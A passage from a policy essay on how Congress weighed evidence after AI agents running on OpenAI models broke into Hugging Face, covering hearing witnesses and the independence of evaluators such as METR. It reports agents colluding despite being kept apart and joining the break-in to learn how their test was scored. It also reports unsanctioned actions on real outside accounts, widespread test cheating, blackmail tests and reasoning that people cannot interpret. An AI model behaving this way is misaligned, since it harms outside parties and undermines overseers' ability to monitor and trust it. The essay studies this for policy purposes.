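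Several witnesses recommended remedies close to their own work. Paul Ohm, a law professor, wanted legislators to consider strict liability, which would make companies pay for serious harm without proof of fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Kurt Gaudette, from an industrial cybersecurity firm, asked for better information sharing about attacks. Hawley might therefore want to hear from more than one kind of expert, though the overlap doesn't discredit the advice, since people often choose their work because they think it matters.

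The senators voiced some of the missing disagreement themselves. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. All of them heard this exchange, which wouldn't have happened if each side had briefed only its own allies.

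| Reading of the finding | Who supplied it, and to whom | Did the recipients already agree? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests show a need for federal testing and export controls | Clark, to a House committee | On export controls, largely; on testing, unclear | Questions at the hearing, but no bill that clearly resulted |
| The break-in calls for an investigation of OpenAI | Public Citizen, to all of Congress | Casar did; unknown for most members | Letters from both parties and a Senate hearing |
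| The break-in shows that Congress needs facts about models inside companies | Covino and colleagues, to Congress | Casar was already asking | Possibly four of the questions in his letter |
| The break-in is a warning, and OpenAI is acting on it | OpenAI, to members and the public | Several critics did not | More questions from Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley |
| Safeguards can obstruct defenders | Hugging Face, in public | Unknown | A passage in the letter from Ogles and Ramirez |
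| AI companies need independent evaluation | Apollo Research, to Hawley's subcommittee | Hawley had already sponsored a bill on evaluation | No new bill that clearly resulted |

The table leaves out private lobbying because no public record shows what company lobbyists or safety groups told members about the break-in. The public exchanges fit the subsidy theory better than a theory of direct persuasion, since the most active legislators mostly had a position or a bill before they received the evidence. But the break-in itself may have made them work harder, with or without help from lobbyists.

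### How independent are the evaluators?

A legislator who distrusts both sides can look for someone with less at stake. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

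METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI and Casar had both said the agents were looking for the answers. Neither OpenAI nor its critics had an obvious interest in looking for this mistake, so competition between them might never have exposed it.

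METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report marks. More unusually, METR admits that it needs good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions.

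The limits on scope probably matter more than the free access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. A charge of negligence would depend on those questions. With them excluded, the investigators could tell Congress what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

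Casar complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access, and Blumenthal objected that OpenAI had set the terms. Both criticisms are fair, but there would have been no outside account without OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to give them fuller records after they reported gaps. Because METR published the limits of its work, legislators could cite those limits to argue for audits that a company cannot restrict.

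Evaluators have policy aims as well. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and submit the most serious to independent investigation. METR would be an obvious candidate to do some of that work. It doesn't charge companies for such assessments, so it would gain access and influence more than money. Legislators should still know that the organisation describing the problem also has a preferred solution.

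Government bodies also report such findings. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during its tests. Think tanks help spread these results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) cited the institute's finding that every leading model it tested had cheated or tried to, along with METR's estimate that cheating accounted for at least one in six successes on its hardest tasks.

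Because these bodies are publicly funded, they do not need company money, but they still depend on companies for access. Clark told Congress that Anthropic's testing agreement with the federal government was voluntary and left the company free to decide whether and when to release a model. Officials also work for governments that may want a domestic AI industry to grow. They might still have some of the extra credibility that the nonpartisan staffer seemed to have over the outside advocate in the experiment on veterans' bills.

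All of these evaluators need evidence they can read. METR's team worked from about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning. Sen. Blumenthal's office cites warnings from safety researchers that changes in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could make a similar investigation harder. At the Senate hearing, Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. If reasoning that people can't clearly interpret becomes common, even a company that wants to disclose everything may have little evidence to show legislators why its agents acted as they did.
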